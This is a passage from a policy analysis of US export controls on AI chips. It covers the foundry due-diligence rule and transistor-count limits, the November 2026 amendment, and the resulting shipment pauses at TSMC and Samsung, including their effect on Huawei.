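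Gaming chips are over the limit too. Nvidia's RTX 5070, a mid-range graphics card from 2025, has 31.1 billion transistors, and AMD's RX 9070 XT has 53.9 billion. The RTX 5070 has a TPP of about 1,980 on 263 square millimetres, which would meet the density test if Nvidia sold it for data centres, but it is exempt as a gaming chip. Phone chips are close to the limit. MediaTek's 2024 flagship, the Dimensity 9400, has 29.1 billion transistors, so a successor with about 3% more would reach 30 billion.

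These errors have little effect on Apple, Nvidia, AMD and MediaTek, because all four are approved designers. They matter more for a new company that wants to sell competing laptop or gaming chips and is neither an approved nor an authorized designer.

### How fast the limits rise

The limit rises from 30 billion transistors in January 2025 to 40 billion in January 2029, or about 7% a year. Transistor counts in consumer chips have grown faster. The basic chip in Apple's laptop line went from 16 billion transistors in the M1 of 2020 to 28 billion in the M4 of 2024, about 17% a year. At that pace it would pass 40 billion during 2026, more than two years before the limit reaches that level. The Dimensity 9400 had 28% more transistors than the previous year's model. Counts in Nvidia's largest data-centre packages grew faster still, from 21.1 billion in the V100 to 208 billion in the two-die B200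 of 2024, nearly 40% a year.

Performance per transistor has risen less steadily. Nvidia's V100 delivered about 95 TPP per billion transistors, and the A100 delivered 92. The figure more than doubled to 198 in the H100, then fell to 173 in the B200. These four chips show no clear annual trend, but the single-generation jump to the H100 was proportionally larger than the whole planned increase in the limit.

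The two kinds of error therefore do not offset each other. More ordinary chips will outgrow the limit, while the higher limits will let a designer fit more AI performance under them. At the H100's ratio of TPP to transistors, a chip just under the 2029 limit of 40 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 7,900. Nvidia's L4, a data-centre chip without HBM, has 35.8 billion transistors, which puts it just over the 2027 limit. From 2029 a foundry could clear a chip like it from the design file, even though its performance density of 6.6 places it in 3A090.a.

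The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) scheduled increases in the transistor limit only for packages without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). When it explained the rule, it repeated the schedule but gave no reason for the increases, their size or their dates. It probably wanted to make room for consumer chips, which rarely use HBM. Excluding packages with HBM would fit that aim, because large AI models need to move data quickly between memory and processor, and chips without HBM are less useful for them.

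## What the rule has required in practice, and who can still use the count

The presumption does not prohibit anything by itself. If a 3A090.a chip needs no licence for its destination and recipient, the foundry can ship it without rebutting the presumption, whatever the chip's transistor count.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in the same week of January 2025 as the due diligence rule, required a licence for every destination. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes this worldwide requirement as new. The due diligence rule had no worldwide requirement of its own and relied on this one. The AI Diffusion Rule also sorted countries into three tiers and gave most of them a quota of AI chips.

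On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. BIS took another 18 months to formally rescind the rule. Until then, the regulations contained a worldwide licence requirement that BIS had said it would not enforce, without saying what this meant for foundries.

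### Whether the rule still bound foundries

Suppose an unlisted designer in Singapore ordered bare dies from a Taiwanese foundry in late 2025, and no approved packaging company had attested to the transistor count. The foundry would have to presume that the dies were AI chips. On one reading of the announcement, it could still ship them without a licence, because BIS was no longer enforcing the licence requirement for Singapore. On the other reading, BIS had dropped only the AI Diffusion Rule's own tiers and quotas, so the worldwide requirement still applied to foundries and the dies needed a licence.

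The choice of reading mattered much less for openly Chinese customers. Since November 2023, a separate provision has required a licence when an exporter knows that an AI chip is going to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains. It applies wherever the company is located. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it was still in force. The non-enforcement policy did not cover this provision because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*.

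In August 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS to settle the question for foundries. He worried that foundries might start sending unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks, which would greatly increase the risk of another case like Sophgo's.

Moolenaar's worry makes more sense for a front company in Singapore or Taiwan with a hidden Chinese parent than for Sophgo, which was openly Chinese. The 2023 provision would cover a company like Sophgo on either reading. But the provision depends on what the exporter knows about the recipient, and a good front company would keep the foundry from knowing about its parent.

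He proposed two fixes. BIS could issue guidance that the worldwide requirement still applied to foundries, which he said many companies already assumed. Or it could formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packaging companies.

Moolenaar also wrote that "to our knowledge" TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect. His statement is useful evidence because his committee had been investigating this kind of failure and had no obvious reason to flatter TSMC. TSMC also had a strong incentive to be careful while it faced a possible $1 billion penalty. But the statement is not an audit, and in the same letter Moolenaar asked BIS whether it had found any chips diverted because a foundry had ignored the rule.

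### The amendment of November 2026

The next rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals mainly with Chinese companies that rent AI chips in foreign data centres. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention foundries. According to the announcement, the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

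The new rule formally removed the worldwide licence requirement. A 3A090.a chip now needs a licence if it is going to one of these places:

- a country in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, which are US lists based on national security concerns, missile proliferation and arms embargoes; or
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion.

China is on all three lists, and D:4 also includes countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. For the five named countries, BIS exempts chips going to companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, as long as the exporter reports them. The 2023 provision on Chinese-owned companies still applies everywhere.

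BIS therefore adopted half of Moolenaar's second suggested fix. It rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, but neither its summary of the new rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes mentions a separate worldwide requirement for foundries. Moolenaar still welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), though his statement was about AI chips in general.

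The same rule stopped many designers from using the transistor count. 이 (2026) describes the restriction in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report for a South Korean technology newspaper. If a designer is located in any of the countries listed above, or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one, neither the foundry nor an approved packaging company can rebut the presumption by attesting to the count. Only an approved or authorized designer can do so, by making its own attestation.

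BIS's stated reason is that the US government should oversee companies from these countries that use advanced chip factories elsewhere. A more specific worry is that Chinese investors would set up companies in Southeast Asia and split an AI chip into parts that each have fewer transistors than the limit. The worry is reasonable, given how powerful a chip under the limit can be.

The table shows how the options differ for designers in different places.

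| Designer | Can its own attestation rebut the presumption? | Can the transistor count? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | Yes | Not needed |
| Authorized designer, such as a small Taiwanese company | Yes, until its temporary status ends | Yes, if neither it nor its parent is in a listed country |
| Unlisted Chinese designer | No, and it cannot become approved | No, since November 2026 |
| Unlisted Malaysian designer | Only if BIS approves it | No, since November 2026 |
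| Unlisted designer in the Philippines | Only if BIS approves it | Yes |

The unlisted Malaysian designer must now get BIS's approval, or the foundry must get a licence to send it the chip.

Designers who can still use the count often won't need it. If a small Taiwanese designer loses its authorized status in 2027 and the foundry delivers its chips within Taiwan, the presumption seems to trigger no licence requirement. The count would matter if the foundry sent the dies to a Taiwanese company's packaging plant in Malaysia, because Malaysia is now a licensed destination, though BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing that may cover some of these deliveries. The count was once open to designers anywhere, but it now helps a fairly small group with particular supply chains.

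The front company in Taiwan is still a problem. If the foundry believes the company is Taiwanese, a delivery within Taiwan may need no licence, whatever the chip. BIS says foreign foundries must check for direct or indirect Chinese ownership as part of complying with the new data-centre controls. US export law also treats a company as knowing a fact if it was aware that the fact was very likely true and ignored this. These rules constrain foundries, but they depend on the foundry finding the owner, and the original rule was meant to reduce that dependence.

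BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so it could still change any of this.

### What TSMC and Samsung changed

The January 2025 rule changed how TSMC treated Chinese orders. A CSIS analysis that year cited reports that TSMC had stopped shipping orders packaged at plants in China, even when an approved packaging company owned the plant. The rule's text did not clearly require this.

Chinese designers could not be approved or authorized, so CSIS advised them to hire approved packaging companies outside China. This was the legal way to keep buying advanced chips, and it suited ordinary products. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a 2025 phone processor made by TSMC at 3 nm, has 19 billion transistors, comfortably under the limit. Some AI chip designers could also still use TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November 2026, according to one person with direct knowledge cited in *TSMC tightens China AI chip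 curbs* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Reuters could not verify how those orders had been arranged.

The same report, citing two other people, says TSMC has told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer gets a US licence. These customers can generally still use the older 28 nm and 40 nm processes, but only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. The presumption does not cover ordinary 28 nm chips, so TSMC seems to be adding a safety margin. It has also begun looking more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, the US, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. TSMC itself said only that it would comply with the new rules.

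Samsung has told some Chinese customers that it will stop certain shipments until they have licences, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 박 (2026) in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*. The report named ByteDance and Kunlun, Baidu's AI chip business, as Samsung customers. It did not establish how many shipments had stopped, and not all chips for these companies were affected.

The pauses have extended beyond Chinese designers and AI chips. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reports that TSMC has also held shipments to several non-Chinese designers while it checks whether it can supply them. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026) lists phone, television and car chips among the products at risk.

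Two rules together caused these pauses. The 2023 provision requires a licence for AI chips going to Chinese-owned companies, and the presumption makes a foundry treat a phone chip as an AI chip. Before November, the transistor count kept most phone chips outside the licence requirement, but it no longer can. It is too early to tell how much the pauses will reduce production, because that depends on how quickly BIS issues licences.

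### Costs and who bears them

Foundries do most of the vetting and reporting under the rule, and they can also lose orders because of it. CSIS pointed out that a foundry might be unable to ship a chip well below the performance limits because nobody acceptable could attest to it. This happened to phone chips in November 2026, much as CSIS had predicted.

CSIS also doubted whether BIS had the capacity to enforce the two January 2025 rules. Most of its examples were about tracking national quotas under the AI Diffusion Rule, which no longer apply, but staff time is still a concern. BIS has already needed an extra eight months to process designers' applications, and it must now also handle licence applications for Chinese phone and car chips. Its 2025 estimate of 375 extra applications a year assumed that Chinese designers could use the count, so the real number will probably be higher.

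The Semiconductor Industry Association warned in March 2025 that foreign packaging companies would take business from American ones if BIS did not recognise the overseas subsidiaries of approved US companies. It also said that US export controls were pushing customers towards suppliers outside the United States, but gave no figures. A customer who wants a leading-edge chip has few alternatives to TSMC and Samsung, both of which follow the US rules. The argument is stronger for packaging and for older advanced processes such as 14 nm, where a Chinese customer could turn to SMIC.

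The concern in South Korea is lost orders. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung, Nepes and SFA Semicon, and 이 reports that smaller chip designers had been the main users of the transistor-count routes. Korean designers can still use those routes, so the damage depends on how much of the packaging companies' work came from China, Southeast Asia and the other listed places.

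박 reports that an industry source told the Financial Times the US would probably license consumer phone chips, but that the delays could seriously disrupt production. This is a substantial burden on chips that pose little risk. SIA's proposed exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors would have spared many simpler products, though not a phone processor like Xiaomi's. But BIS had good reason not to leave the 30 billion limit open to Chinese AI chip designers, who could have used it to get quite powerful chips. A lower limit for packages without HBM might have blocked most of those chips while burdening phone makers less.

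### Huawei's supply after TSMC stopped

TSMC had suspended shipments to Sophgo three months before the due diligence rule existed, so the rule did not end Huawei's supply of TSMC dies. Sophgo's place on the Entity List would have been enough to stop its orders even without the rule.

The rule also could not affect the dies that Huawei already had. In October 2025 TechInsights found TSMC dies in samples of the Ascend 910C, a newer Huawei processor with two main dies. TSMC said they appeared to be the same dies as those found a year earlier, not ones it had made since. If Huawei received about 3 million dies, it had enough for up to 1.5 million of these processors, before any losses in packaging.

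That is a lot compared with estimates of what Huawei could make. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei was planning for as many as 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, including dies from its stock. These numbers are hard to reconcile, and neither is broken down into dies from TSMC and dies from SMIC.

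Other controls limit what Huawei can do with its dies. In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China and said that every type of HBM then in production exceeded the new threshold, according to Cleary Trade Watch. A shortage of finished Ascend processors could therefore be due to a lack of memory. US, Dutch and Japanese restrictions on chipmaking equipment also affect SMIC's output.

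The due diligence rule itself would help by stopping Huawei from replacing its stock through another front company. The House Select Committee on China says TSMC has cut ties with other companies over concerns like those about Sophgo, which suggests that TSMC has become harder to deceive. But TSMC was also under investigation and had its own reasons to be careful, so it is difficult to say how much the rule contributed.
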